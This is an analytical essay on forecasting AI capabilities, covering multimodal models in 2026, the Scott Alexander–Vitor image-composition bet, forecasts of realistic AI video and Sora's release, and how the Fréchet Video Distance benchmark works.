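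So a research group had a system covering the question's four modalities in May 2023. The Manifold question has no quality criterion, so a public OpenAI version of CoDi would arguably have been enough for a Yes. But CoDi generated text with a decoder based on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and would have been useless as a chatbot. OpenAI had little reason to sell something like that, because customers wanted a strong language model that could also produce the other modalities. CoDi is not evidence that such a model was close.

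### What the Qwen models accept and return

All three generations of Qwen-Omni accept text, images, audio and video, and return text and speech. That allows 15 sets of inputs and 3 sets of outputs, or 45 combinations. Between March 2025 and April 2026, Alibaba improved the models a good deal without adding an output modality. Qwen3-Omni generates speech in ten languages (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025), and Qwen3.5-Omni does so in 36 languages and dialects, according to the Qwen Team. In theory, the larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni starts to reply 0.44 seconds after spoken input and 0.65 seconds after video when serving a single user.

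The model can take in far more audio than video. It has room for 256,000 tokens, enough for more than ten hours of audio but only 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame per second. Audio takes 6.25 tokens per second, and the video limit implies about 640 tokens per second, roughly a hundred times as many.

These reports are also evidence on whether extra modalities make a model worse at reasoning, which is one possible reason OpenAI's flagships are text-only. Both the 2025 and the 2026 report claim that the omni model matches Qwen models of the same size on text and vision. This is fairly good evidence that adding audio input need not make a model worse at other tasks. It is weaker evidence about adding output modalities, because the Thinker still produces only text and the Talker generates the speech. A single network that had to generate both images and proofs might face a harder trade-off.

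### What Gemini Omni accepts and returns

The slogan of Google's Gemini Omni, "anything from any input", comes closest to the Manifold question, but the first model, Gemini Omni Flash, makes video with sound. Google demonstrated it in May 2026 with a prompt that combined text, an image, a video and a piece of music, and asked for lights that moved to the beat. In the same announcement, Google limited audio references to voices at first, so users could not yet have reproduced the demonstration.

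By August, Google DeepMind listed text, images and video, but not audio, as inputs for developers. Generated clips ran from three to ten seconds at up to 4K resolution, and uploaded videos could be up to ten seconds long. On 5 November, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced 15-second clips and a 30% price cut. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that the Gemini app at first offered the new version only to subscribers to Google's Ultra plan, though free users could try some of it in Google's video tools.

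Google had promised image and audio output "in time". Six months after the launch, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* product page still read "starting with video" and described turning any reference into "a single, cohesive output". A video with a soundtrack probably meets the question's example of text to video plus audio, but it doesn't meet image to audio, since the user gets a video file.

At least one limit on Gemini Omni is deliberate. Google DeepMind says in the model card that Omni Flash can change what people say in a video, and that Google is restricting this while it works out how to offer it safely. A forecaster who counts only the abilities available to users would record this one as absent.

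### Modalities by model in late 2026

The last column counts the question's 225 combinations, on the generous assumption that a model can mix its listed modalities freely.

| Model | Date | Accepts | Returns | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | text, image | text | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | text, image, very probably video, perhaps audio | text | 3 to 15 |
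| Gemini 4 Live (Google) | December 2026 | text, image, audio, video | text, audio | 45 |
| Gemini Omni (Google, product page) | November 2026 | text, image, audio, video | video with sound | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni (Alibaba) | April 2026 | text, image, audio, video | text, audio | 45 |

The Argon row is uncertain because the sources disagree about the model's inputs. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, a page on a model-comparison site, lists only text and image input. But *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows the model reconstructing scenes from robot cameras and from video filmed by people at work. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* also list a video-processing feature for "Gemini 3.5 Pro and later models". An older flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, took text, images, video and audio according to Google's *Gemini models*, and it would be strange for Google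 to have removed some of these. All the listings agree on text output.

Image input has become standard, and video input is common outside OpenAI's flagship. Output has spread much less. Models built for conversation produce speech and a model built for video produces video, but none of the five lists still images as an output. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has separate entries for its image generator, Nano Banana 2.1, its audio models, and its music generator, Lyria 3.5. Google covers every output in the Manifold question, but only across several models.

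No model in the table comes near the 105 combinations that OpenAI claimed for GPT-4o in 2024. GPT-4o is the broadest general model OpenAI has announced, although it is one of the company's older models. A forecaster who extrapolated from it would have expected later models to be broader.

At OpenAI and Google, the most capable models are not the most multimodal. Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced in *Gemini 4 Argon* as Google's latest frontier model, returns only text. Google's models that speak are built on older ones. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, which relays Google's model card, describes Gemini 4 Live as based mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, the flagship of November 2025, with some abilities from a newer model. Gemini 4 Live's knowledge ends in January 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) names the same base for a predecessor released about eight months earlier.

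The flagships do lead in understanding what they see. Rao reports that Argon scores 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical space, the highest of any frontier model. Google also had Argon control a four-legged robot that learned to step on the pedal of a bin and throw away cans. A model can operate a robot, an image generator or a voice system by writing code and commands, so its developer has less reason to build in outputs other than text.

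## The 2022 bet on images that match a complex prompt

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander and a commenter called Vitor bet $100 on whether an image model could, by June 2025, draw scenes that matched a complicated prompt in every detail. The bet tested the quality of the images, whereas a model can meet an availability criterion by returning a picture that has little to do with the request. The rules did not require a model to produce matching images reliably. Alexander declared victory after three months, retracted the claim, and eventually won with GPT-4o.

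### The disagreement

Alexander wanted designs for stained glass windows about the virtues of rationality, so he tried DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time. *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows* describes how DALL-E 2 failed to separate style from subject. When he added a moose to a window of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, the stained glass became an object in the picture instead of its style. When he replaced the moose with a reindeer, DALL-E 2 put a red and white cap on Brahe. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven carrying a key, none of the images showed a raven with the key in its mouth. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and he expected them to go away after a few months of research.

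Vitor called this naive. He argued that systems like DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander offered a bet on the raven window alone. Vitor wanted several prompts that stacked concepts in different ways, and they settled on five:

- **Raven:** stained glass of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
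- **Cat:** an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- **Llama:** digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- **Fox:** a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- **Farmer:** pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

On 1 June 2025, they would give each prompt to the best available model and generate ten images. A prompt would pass if at least one image was correct "in every particular", and Alexander would win if three of the five passed. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

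In *My Bet*, Alexander said he was confident because he had noticed a pattern. Someone, usually the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, would publish a list of tasks a new model failed, and the next model would do most of them. Alexander reran nine prompts Marcus had used against GPT-2 and found that a newer model got five to seven right. He acknowledged that this didn't refute Marcus, since a model can do every task on such a list and still lack something people have.

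### Why composition was hard

Composition here means combining objects, attributes and relations as the prompt describes. DALL-E 2 was bad at it largely because it relied on CLIP to process prompts. OpenAI had trained CLIP to match images with their captions. For a photo of an astronaut holding a fox, most of the wrong captions would be about unrelated things, such as soup or bridges. CLIP could identify the right caption from "astronaut" and "fox" alone, so it could do well without encoding who was holding whom. DALL-E 2 generated its image from CLIP's summary of the prompt and filled in missing details with common combinations.

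The data-labelling company Surge AI compared DALL-E 2 to a "bag-of-words" model, which represents which words occur but not how they relate. When Surge asked for a red cat on a blue dog, with a black pig in the sky, none of the dogs was blue, and the sky had birds or planes instead of a pig. The bet's prompts were difficult for the same reason. One included a fox wearing lipstick, but lipstick is far more common on people, and in Alexander's first images the astronaut was wearing it.

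Developers later changed several parts of this process. Google's Imagen processed prompts with a language model trained on ordinary text, where word order matters. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on detailed captions written by another model, because web captions rarely describe where everything is. GPT-4o generated images with the same network that processed the prompt. OpenAI has published too little about GPT-4o to show how much each change contributed. Still, most of these changes improved how models handle language, which is roughly where Alexander had expected the solution to come from.

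### The first claim of victory

In September 2022, at Alexander's request, a Google employee ran the prompts through two unreleased models, Imagen and Parti. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander judged that Imagen passed on three prompts (cat, llama and farmer), Parti on two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion on none. Parti got a third prompt right in its eleventh image, but the limit was ten.

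Imagen would not generate images of people, so Alexander had replaced all the humans in the prompts with robots. This probably made some prompts easier and others harder. Top hats are more common on men than on robots, so a model was probably less likely to move the hat from the cat to the robot. But a robot farmer is harder to recognise as a farmer, and Alexander asked readers to make allowances for that.

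Many readers objected that the images didn't match the prompts. Surge AI then asked ten of its raters whether they did. Nine approved of the best cat image, and five approved of the best llama, whose "bell" looked to some raters like a globe. The images for the other three prompts failed. Surge also showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. None of the sample guesses it published mentioned a farmer, a cathedral, lipstick or a bell on a tail. Guessing the prompt is a stricter test than judging whether a picture fits a known one, because people who know what to look for tend to find it.

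Alexander withdrew his claim. In the retraction, preserved on the archive page *Edwin Chen*, he wrote that most people thought one or two images matched rather than three, and he apologised to Vitor. Marcus had also suggested that Google had fooled Alexander. In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander denied this and said any fault was his own, but he maintained that Imagen's progress was "some evidence" that ordinary improvements could fix composition.

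### The later tests

Forecasters expected the bet to end soon. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win in 2023, as judged by Edwin Chen, Surge's founder. The question closed on 31 December 2023, and its page shows a community prediction of 90% from 85 forecasters. Alexander later cited a figure of 62% from prediction markets.

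Both forecasts favored the outcome that didn't happen. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, gave DALL-E 3 two passes out of five and Midjourney none. The Brier scores are 0.81 for the 90% forecast and 0.38 for the 62% one. The forecasters were not far wrong about the technology, since DALL-E 3 was one pass short of the three it needed and came close on the fox prompt. In one image the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut, and in another the astronaut held a fox that seemed to have its tongue out. Forecasters had to predict both how good the models would be and how strictly Chen would judge near misses.

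The result also counts against Alexander's own forecast. In 2022 he predicted that a DALL-E 3 would appear within a year or two, be much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and solve all these problems. DALL-E 3 did appear within that time, but it failed three of the five prompts.

Late in 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* reported that Google's Imagen 3 passed four of the prompts, with only four images per prompt. Alexander graded a similar set of Imagen 3 pictures from December and counted three passes, because the raven picture wasn't stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. Three passes would have won him the bet, but he could not reach Chen for a ruling and left the bet open.

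On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that it got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. GPT-4o could probably have won earlier, because *Adventures in pixel space*, posted on 30 March 2025, reports that it correctly composed an image Alexander had wanted in 2022.

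| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Chen) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander, Gwern) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | pass | pass (9 of 10 images) | pass | pass |
| Farmer | fail | pass (2 of 10) | pass | pass |
| Llama | raters split 5–5 | fail (0 of 10) | pass | pass |
| Raven | fail | fail (0 of 10) | fail | pass |
| Fox | fail | fail (0 of 10) | fail | pass |

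### One good image in ten

Suppose that each image has a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten is right is:

q = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The chance that at least three of the five prompts pass is then:

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵ = 0.77

A model that gets nine out of ten images wrong would win the bet about three times in four. With only one attempt per prompt, it would win less than 1% of the time.

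| Chance that one image is right | At least one of ten is right | Wins with ten images per prompt | Wins with one image per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 50% |

In 2022, shortly after making the bet, Vitor wrote that counting only the best sample made the AI's task too easy, but that he wouldn't try to back out over it.

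In practice, the requirement to pass three different prompts made the bet harder than the table suggests, because prompts differ in difficulty. Surge AI judged 11 of DALL-E 3's 50 images correct, or 22%. If every prompt had had that success rate, DALL-E 3 would have won more than 99% of the time. It lost because nine of the 11 correct images were pictures of the cat. Ten attempts at a prompt help a great deal, but only if the model sometimes gets that prompt right.

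GPT-4o's result was also stronger than the bet required. A model that gets half its images right would succeed on the first attempt at all five prompts only about 3% of the time. So GPT-4o's success rate on these prompts was probably well above 50%, assuming the reader didn't select the best pictures.

### What the win shows about understanding

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered composition. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and that developers can fix any known failure by adding suitable examples. He also found new failures within minutes. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when he asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels.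 In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

Contamination can't explain everything, because GPT-4o also drew a scene that Marcus made up, in which a scientist at a nightclub balanced a red basketball on a blue frisbee. But Marcus is right that Alexander should have tested for contamination. When Alexander reran the old GPT-2 prompts in 2022, he also tried a similar new example each time to rule out special training. His 2025 post has no such check for the five pictures. It includes one harder prompt, for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key, but GPT-4o didn't get it quite right.

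Alexander sees these failures as a matter of degree. He thinks people call pattern-matching "real understanding" once the patterns are deep enough, and he likens a model drawing a crowded scene to a person trying to remember a long instruction heard once. A calculation gives his view some support. Marcus's stage scene has about a dozen details. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it gets the whole scene right only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). It then has a 27% chance of failing four times in a row, but a 96% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten. Alexander's bet counts one success in ten as a pass, while Marcus treats failures as counterexamples, so both could be describing the same model.

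The calculation can't show that GPT-4o's errors were random slips. Marcus's examples mostly involve unusual numbers of body parts, and a model that always draws the usual number would fail however many attempts it had. Repeating his prompt a hundred times would help distinguish the two explanations. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

### Harder tests in 2025 and 2026

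Researchers measure composition with hundreds of prompts. *Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes two common tests. T2I-CompBench++ covers eight areas, including colour, texture, counting, and spatial relations in two and three dimensions. GenEval checks simpler requirements, such as whether an image has the right number of objects in the right colours and positions. The paper's T2I-CompBench++ evaluation uses one image per prompt, which measures reliability much better than picking the best of ten would.

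GenEval has become too easy for current models, and its automatic marker makes too many mistakes. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 recheck 227 images that the marker had rejected, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (84%) correct. This suggests that most of the remaining "failures" were the marker's mistakes, although the recheck could only raise the score because it didn't cover accepted images. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) therefore also uses GenEval2, a harder successor with 800 prompts.

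*LLaDA-Image* (2026) also warns that GenEval rankings can differ substantially from people's preferences. On a broader image benchmark, it gives overall scores of 54.1 to GPT-Image 1, the developer version of GPT-4o's image generator, 59.7 to GPT-Image 1.5 and 64.7 to GPT-Image 2. OpenAI's generators have kept improving since the bet ended, but an overall score doesn't show how much of the gain is in composition. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) has a judge model give each picture 56 separate scores before combining them, which makes it easier to see where a generator is weak. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) notes that rankings can change substantially with the type of prompt a test emphasises. It also describes newer tests in which the model has to use common sense or arithmetic to infer a requirement.

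Marcus titled a 2022 essay after a horse riding an astronaut, a reversal that was difficult for image models of the time. In April 2026, Willison (2026) shared a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle. The model also added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". The 2022 bet required every detail of a scene to be correct, but its rules did not specify whether an extra object would count as a mistake.

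## A realistic two-minute video

Unlike the single pictures in Alexander's bet, a video has to keep its scene consistent from frame to frame. Metaculus' *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video* (2019) invited forecasts of when a model would produce two minutes of such video at a resolution of 256 × 256 or better. Forecasters expected it by early 2023. On what seems the most natural reading of the question, it happened in about October 2025, but a lenient judge could say 2022 and a strict one could say it hasn't happened yet.

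### The forecast and the size of the task

The question opened on 2 September 2019 and closed to new forecasts on 31 December 2021. The final median of its 74 forecasters was 29 January 2023, about 13 months after the close, with quartiles at 18 June 2022 and 31 December 2023. They gave a 1.7% probability to dates after August 2031. They made these forecasts before Meta and Google showed their text-to-video models in the autumn of 2022.

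At 24 frames per second, two minutes is 2,880 frames, and every pixel has three colour values:

2,880 × 256 × 256 × 3 ≈ 566 million values

VentureBeat's *DeepMind's AI learns to generate realistic videos by watching YouTube clips* describes what was possible around the time the question opened. DeepMind's DVD-GAN made 256 × 256 clips of up to 48 frames, or two seconds at 24 frames per second. To make a two-minute video, a model would have to produce 60 times as many frames at a resolution DeepMind had already reached. The headline called even the two-second clips "realistic", which shows how loosely people use the word.

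The amount of data turned out not to be the main obstacle. A 20-second clip at 1080p (1,920 × 1,080 pixels) has about 3 billion colour values, five times as many as the video in the question, and OpenAI was selling clips of that length and resolution by December 2024. Consistency is harder. Suppose that a model has a chance p of getting through any five seconds without a visible error, independently of the rest. Two minutes is 24 such stretches, so:

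chance of a clean two-minute video = p²⁴

If p is 90%, only 8% of two-minute videos are clean. For an even chance, p has to be about 97%.

### Clip length from 2022 to 2026

A model can generate a whole clip at once, so that every part can influence every other part. This helps with consistency, but if a transformer compares every piece of the clip with every other piece, going from five seconds to two minutes takes 24² = 576 times as many comparisons. A model can also extend a clip by continuing from its last few frames. The clip can then run for as long as the user likes, but errors build up, and a person who leaves the picture may come back looking different. Users can also join separately generated shots, as film editors do.

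Meta's Make-A-Video and Google's Imagen Video, both from autumn 2022, made clips of about five seconds. *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* (2025), a technical history, describes their output as relatively low-resolution and short. Google's Phenaki, also from that autumn, extended a video through a series of prompts. Its longest examples ran for about two minutes, but they were clearly not real footage, and their resolution was 128 × 128, a quarter of the pixels that Metaculus required.

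Most models at that time generated a few key frames and had other models fill in the gaps, which often made the motion incoherent. Google's Lumiere, which Willison described in January 2024, generated the full clip at once, but its training videos were only 80 frames long, or five seconds at 16 frames per second. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) presented Sora, which could generate up to a minute of video, twelve times the length of Lumiere's training videos. Outsiders could not use the model.

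The version OpenAI released ten months later made clips of up to 20 seconds. In *Sora is here* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that the model often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions over long durations. When Willison asked it for a pelican riding a bicycle along a coastal path, the pelican turned about halfway through the clip into one cycling the other way.

For a long time after that, clips hardly got longer. *SkyReels-V2* (SkyReels Team, 2025) gives 5 to 10 seconds as the usual length and explains that developers had put resolution first. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, added sound but made eight-second clips. In July 2026, ByteDance raised the single-pass limit of its Seedance model from 15 to 30 seconds, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*. TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 video generation model* (2026) reports that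 longer videos take several rounds of extension.

The quality of those 30 seconds matters as much as the length. In November 2026, the Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which also generates 30 seconds in one pass, at 1080p. 智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026) tested it with a scene of an astronaut on a video call with his daughter. The framing changed several times, but the spacesuit, its badge, a baby photo pegged beside the screen and a red sticker on the girl's forehead stayed the same throughout. This is only one clip, but earlier models tended to lose small objects like these.

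Researchers went past two minutes earlier than the commercial services. The project page for *Self-Forcing++*, by a team from two American universities and ByteDance, was online by October 2025 and shows videos of 1 minute 40 seconds and 3 minutes 44 seconds. In June 2026, 机器之心's *视频AI卷向5分钟* reported on JoyAI-Echo, an open model from the Chinese retailer JD that keeps faces and voices consistent for up to five minutes. One example lasts two and a half minutes and has more than ten shots, all made in a single generation. According to the article, most rival models stopped at 20 seconds.

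| Date | Model | Length in one generation | Longer videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | DVD-GAN | 48 frames (2 s at 24 fps) | |
| Autumn 2022 | Make-A-Video | about 5 s | |
| Autumn 2022 | Phenaki | a few seconds | about 2 min, by extension |
| January 2024 | Lumiere | 5 s | |
| February 2024 | Sora (preview) | 60 s | |
| December 2024 | Sora (release) | 20 s | by extension |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 | 8 s | by extension |
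| October 2025 | Self-Forcing++ (research) | | 3 min 44 s, generated piece by piece |
| June 2026 | JoyAI-Echo (open model) | up to 5 min, in several shots | |
| July 2026 | Seedance 2.5 | 30 s | by extension |
| November 2026 | MAGI-2 | 30 s | |

The commercial models in the table still generate video only half as long in one pass as OpenAI showed in February 2024, probably in part because customers don't need more. A film shot rarely lasts 30 seconds, so someone making an advertisement gains more from a character who looks the same in six short shots than from one long shot.

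Products advertised as making much longer videos usually coordinate many steps. In October 2026 the video platform Higgsfield raised its limit from one minute to ten by adding GPT-6 Astra, which outputs only text. According to IT之家's *AI长视频时代来临* (2026), Astra acts as an agent that calls outside tools, such as 3D modelling tools, to keep characters and scenes consistent. Deciding whether such a video counts as the work of "a generative model" raises the same problem as deciding whether ChatGPT's pictures count as the work of GPT-5.

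### When each condition was met

DeepMind had met the resolution requirement before the question opened, and by 2022 other researchers had met the resolution and length requirements together. *StyleGAN-V* (Skorokhodov, 2022) presents a model that can generate videos of any length, and reports testing it on four datasets at 256 × 256 and one at 1,024 × 1,024. The same year, PLAI, a research group at the University of British Columbia, described "photo-realistic" videos more than an hour long, generated by a model that processed no more than 20 frames at once.

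However, these videos showed a narrow range of subjects. StyleGAN-V learned from one kind of footage at a time, such as faces or skies. PLAI's model imitated a driving simulator, Minecraft and a set of mazes, so at best it could faithfully reproduce computer graphics. But the question's title refers to a generative model, not to text-to-video, and it doesn't restrict the subject. If a two-minute video of the sky is enough, the event happened in 2022 and the forecast was excellent.

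Most people would expect more than that from "a realistic 2-minute video", at least a model that can make a video of something on request. On this reading, Self-Forcing++ is the earliest good candidate. Its prompt describes a tropical fish gliding through a reef with swaying coral and rising bubbles. This is an easy subject, because there are no hands or conversations to get wrong and few viewers know exactly how a reef fish turns. If the video must include people and speech, the earliest candidate is JoyAI-Echo, from June 2026. A judge might reject its two-and-a-half-minute example because it imitates Pixar animation, but the model also made a live-action-style Batman sequence of more than two minutes, which is a better fit.

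| Reading of the question | Earliest date | Position in the 2021 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right length and resolution, any subject | 2022 | around the lower quartile or median |
| Made from a text prompt, plausible to a casual viewer | October 2025 | latest quarter |
| Several shots with people and speech | June 2026 | latest quarter |
| No error that an attentive viewer would notice | unclear | latest quarter |

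If we take October 2025 as the date, the wait was 45 months, while forecasters had expected 13. They were also overconfident, putting half of their probability on a period of only 18 months.

In August 2025, Metaculus still listed the question as waiting to be resolved. That was defensible, because the best candidates came later and the question isn't scheduled to resolve until January 2031. It may also have been neglected. Charles Dillon reports in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* that a person who had written many of the site's overdue AI questions promised to settle up to 40 of them within weeks, but had not done so eighteen months later.

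Dillon's figures also suggest that the forecasters' optimism was fairly typical. Of 41 AI questions that asked for a date, forecasters had given five at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time of the review, but only two had resolved. Five questions are weak evidence, and Dillon thinks a third question should probably have resolved as well. Six of the seven date questions that had resolved did so earlier than expected, but early events are bound to be overrepresented among questions that have already resolved.

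### Five seconds of a moving animal

A Manifold market shows what happens when someone defines "realistic" in detail. Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* set six conditions:

- The background doesn't matter.
- The clip has to be indistinguishable from five seconds of real footage of a single animal in action. Standing, walking and sitting down are not enough, but a snake slithering or a whale jumping would be.
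- There has to be more than one example, though the model may fail most of the time.
- In a compilation of 20 clips presented as real, fewer than 10% of casual but attentive viewers would suspect the generated one.
- Most of the animal is visible, and the frame rate is high enough to judge its movement.
- The model generates new content and doesn't replay or recombine real footage.

In doubtful cases, the market's creator would decide based on whether the model seemed to have the intuitive understanding of animals that nearly all adults have.

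The third condition allows cherry-picking. One trader pointed out that anyone could exploit this by training a model to output one real video of a dog whatever the prompt, or one of five stored videos for some variety. The trader suggested requiring realistic results for most reasonable prompts. The creator declined, arguing that a model can learn how things move and still fail often, that a film studio could use a model that works once in a hundred tries, and that testing many prompts requires public access, which depends on a company's release plans. The compromise was a ban on replayed footage.

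Prices support the argument about usefulness. AiSeek's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash extends video generation to 15 seconds* (2026) gives a rate of $0.07 per second at 720p. At that rate, a hundred five-second attempts would cost $35, and watching them all would take under nine minutes. The argument about understanding is weaker, because one good clip in a hundred could come from a model that has learned how snakes move but often makes errors, or from one that has learned little and produced the clip by chance. The creator later suggested a better test, a set of clips showing similar but distinct movements of the same animal, which would be hard to produce by luck or copying.

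Soon after OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024, the market price was 93%. The market's creator thought this was too high and rejected all of the clips OpenAI had shown. In one, golden retriever puppies moved too little and snow covered part of them. In another, a dalmatian only walked, and it passed through some window blinds. The price fell to 66% on 20 September and 48% on 15 December, and the market resolved No on 31 December. The Brier scores for the three prices are 0.86, 0.44 and 0.23. Traders had seen an impressive preview and underestimated how much better the video had to be to be indistinguishable from real footage.

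The creator then ran the same question for another year as Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?*. It resolved No on 30 January 2026, though the decision was closer than the year before. The creator praised a wildlife film made with Google's Veo 3.1 for some of the best movement so far, but nearly all of it was walking, and the turtles and fish swam for less than five seconds. A Sora video of a snake in a desert came closest to passing, but it was too short and too simple. In another, a mountain goat attacked by a snow leopard moved "kind of like a rag doll".

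This No is less informative than the first. Several rejected clips failed mainly because they were too short. Veo 3.1 made eight-second clips at the time, so a model could fail even if every movement looked natural. One trader posted about 25 links to Sora videos and asked what was wrong with them. The question's creator had not gone through all the submitted videos and advised people to send fewer, better ones. When a rule accepts cherry-picked examples and examples are easy to make, the person who settles the question ends up having to look for the best ones.

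Also, nobody ran the viewer test, which the creator described as approximate. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of viewers suspect a clip would require at least 29 viewers, none of whom suspected it (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The test also doesn't account for false alarms. By 2026 many people suspected genuine videos of being fake, so a real video of a whale might have failed too. Comparing how often viewers suspect the generated clip with how often they suspect the 19 real ones would solve this.

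Other evidence from the same month supports the view that movement was still a weak point. The Markup's *How We Tested AI-Generated Dance Videos* (2026) tested Veo 3.1, Sora 2 and two Chinese models. Videos made from step-by-step instructions for a dance were no more accurate than those made from simple prompts. The Markup used the same style of prompt for every model and concedes that prompts tailored to each model might have worked better.

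If a judge still rejected a five-second video of a leaping animal at the end of 2025, the same judge would hardly have accepted a two-minute one from Self-Forcing++. A two-minute video of a reef or an empty street could still pass, because under the Metaculus title the video's maker can choose the subject.

### The release date of Sora

A laboratory demonstration can be enough to settle either of these questions. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024) was instead about access, which should have been much easier to settle. It opened in April 2024, two months after the preview.

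| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | After 30 December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 15 | 22 December 2024 | 9 February 2025 | 11 May 2025 | 10% |
| July 2025 | 20 | 4 April 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 27 November 2025 | 22.8% |
| October 2025 | 21 | | after 30 December 2025 | | more than 50% |

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December 2024, two months before the median date in the October forecast and 13 days before the lower quartile. The October forecast was respectable, if slightly late. The later rows are strange because Sora had already been on sale for months.

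The forecast Metaculus showed on 4 July 2025 makes little sense, because its lower quartile was three months in the past. A forecaster who believed the release had happened should have put all their probability on 9 December 2024, and one who believed it hadn't should have put none on dates before July. The most likely explanation is that the forecast combined old predictions that nobody had updated with newer ones from forecasters who kept moving the date later because Metaculus had not closed the question, which was still open in October.

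A stricter reading of "publicly release" could also have contributed. At first OpenAI offered Sora only to adults with a Plus or Pro subscription, which started at $20 a month, and excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. But OpenAI extended Sora to Europe at the end of February 2025, so even requiring European access would have put the date 19 days after the October median. Only requiring free access would have kept the question open much longer.

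A betting market with 368 traders avoided the problem by defining what counted as a release. According to Struct's *OpenAI Sora public release in 2024*, an open beta or a waitlist that anyone could join counted, but a closed beta did not. The paid launch on 9 December clearly meets that standard. A waitlist with very few places would also meet it, so Sora could have counted as released months before most people could make a clip.

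## Automatic benchmarks for text-to-video

The creator of Manifold's animal-movement markets had to watch clips and decide whether they looked real. A forecaster can avoid this by defining "state of the art" by a score that a program computes, as in "a model will score at least 90% on VBench before 2028". Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. Unlike a rating based on blind votes, the score doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison. But the program measures only what its designers chose to measure. On the two best-known measures, a model can score well with clips that hardly move or that nobody would want to watch.

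### Fréchet Video Distance

Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, introduced Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares a collection of generated clips with a collection of real ones:

1. I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube videos, turns each clip into a list of numbers, called features.
2. For each collection, the program computes the average of the features (μ) and how they vary together (the covariance matrix, Σ).
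3. It treats both collections as bell curves in many dimensions and computes the distance between them.

With R for real and G for generated, the formula is:

FVD = |μ_R − μ_G|² + Tr(Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and lower scores are better. If there were only one feature, with standard deviation σ, this would reduce to:

FVD = (μ_R − μ_G)² + (σ_R − σ_G)²

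Suppose the feature averages 10 in real clips, with a standard deviation of 3. Model A's clips average 8 with the same standard deviation, so its FVD is 2² + 0² = 4. Model B makes the same clip every time, with a value of 10, so its FVD is 0² + 3² = 9. Model B scores worse because its output has no variety, even if its one clip is flawless. FVD therefore can't rate a single video. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) attributes apparent contradictions in research on such distances to people treating them as a measure of each sample's quality.

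Small differences in FVD mean little. Unterthiner and colleagues found that when two models' scores were less than 50 points apart, human raters agreed with FVD about as often as expected by chance. Even two sets of real clips have an FVD above zero, because each is only a sample. The score depends partly on sample size, so a fair comparison needs the same number of clips every time.

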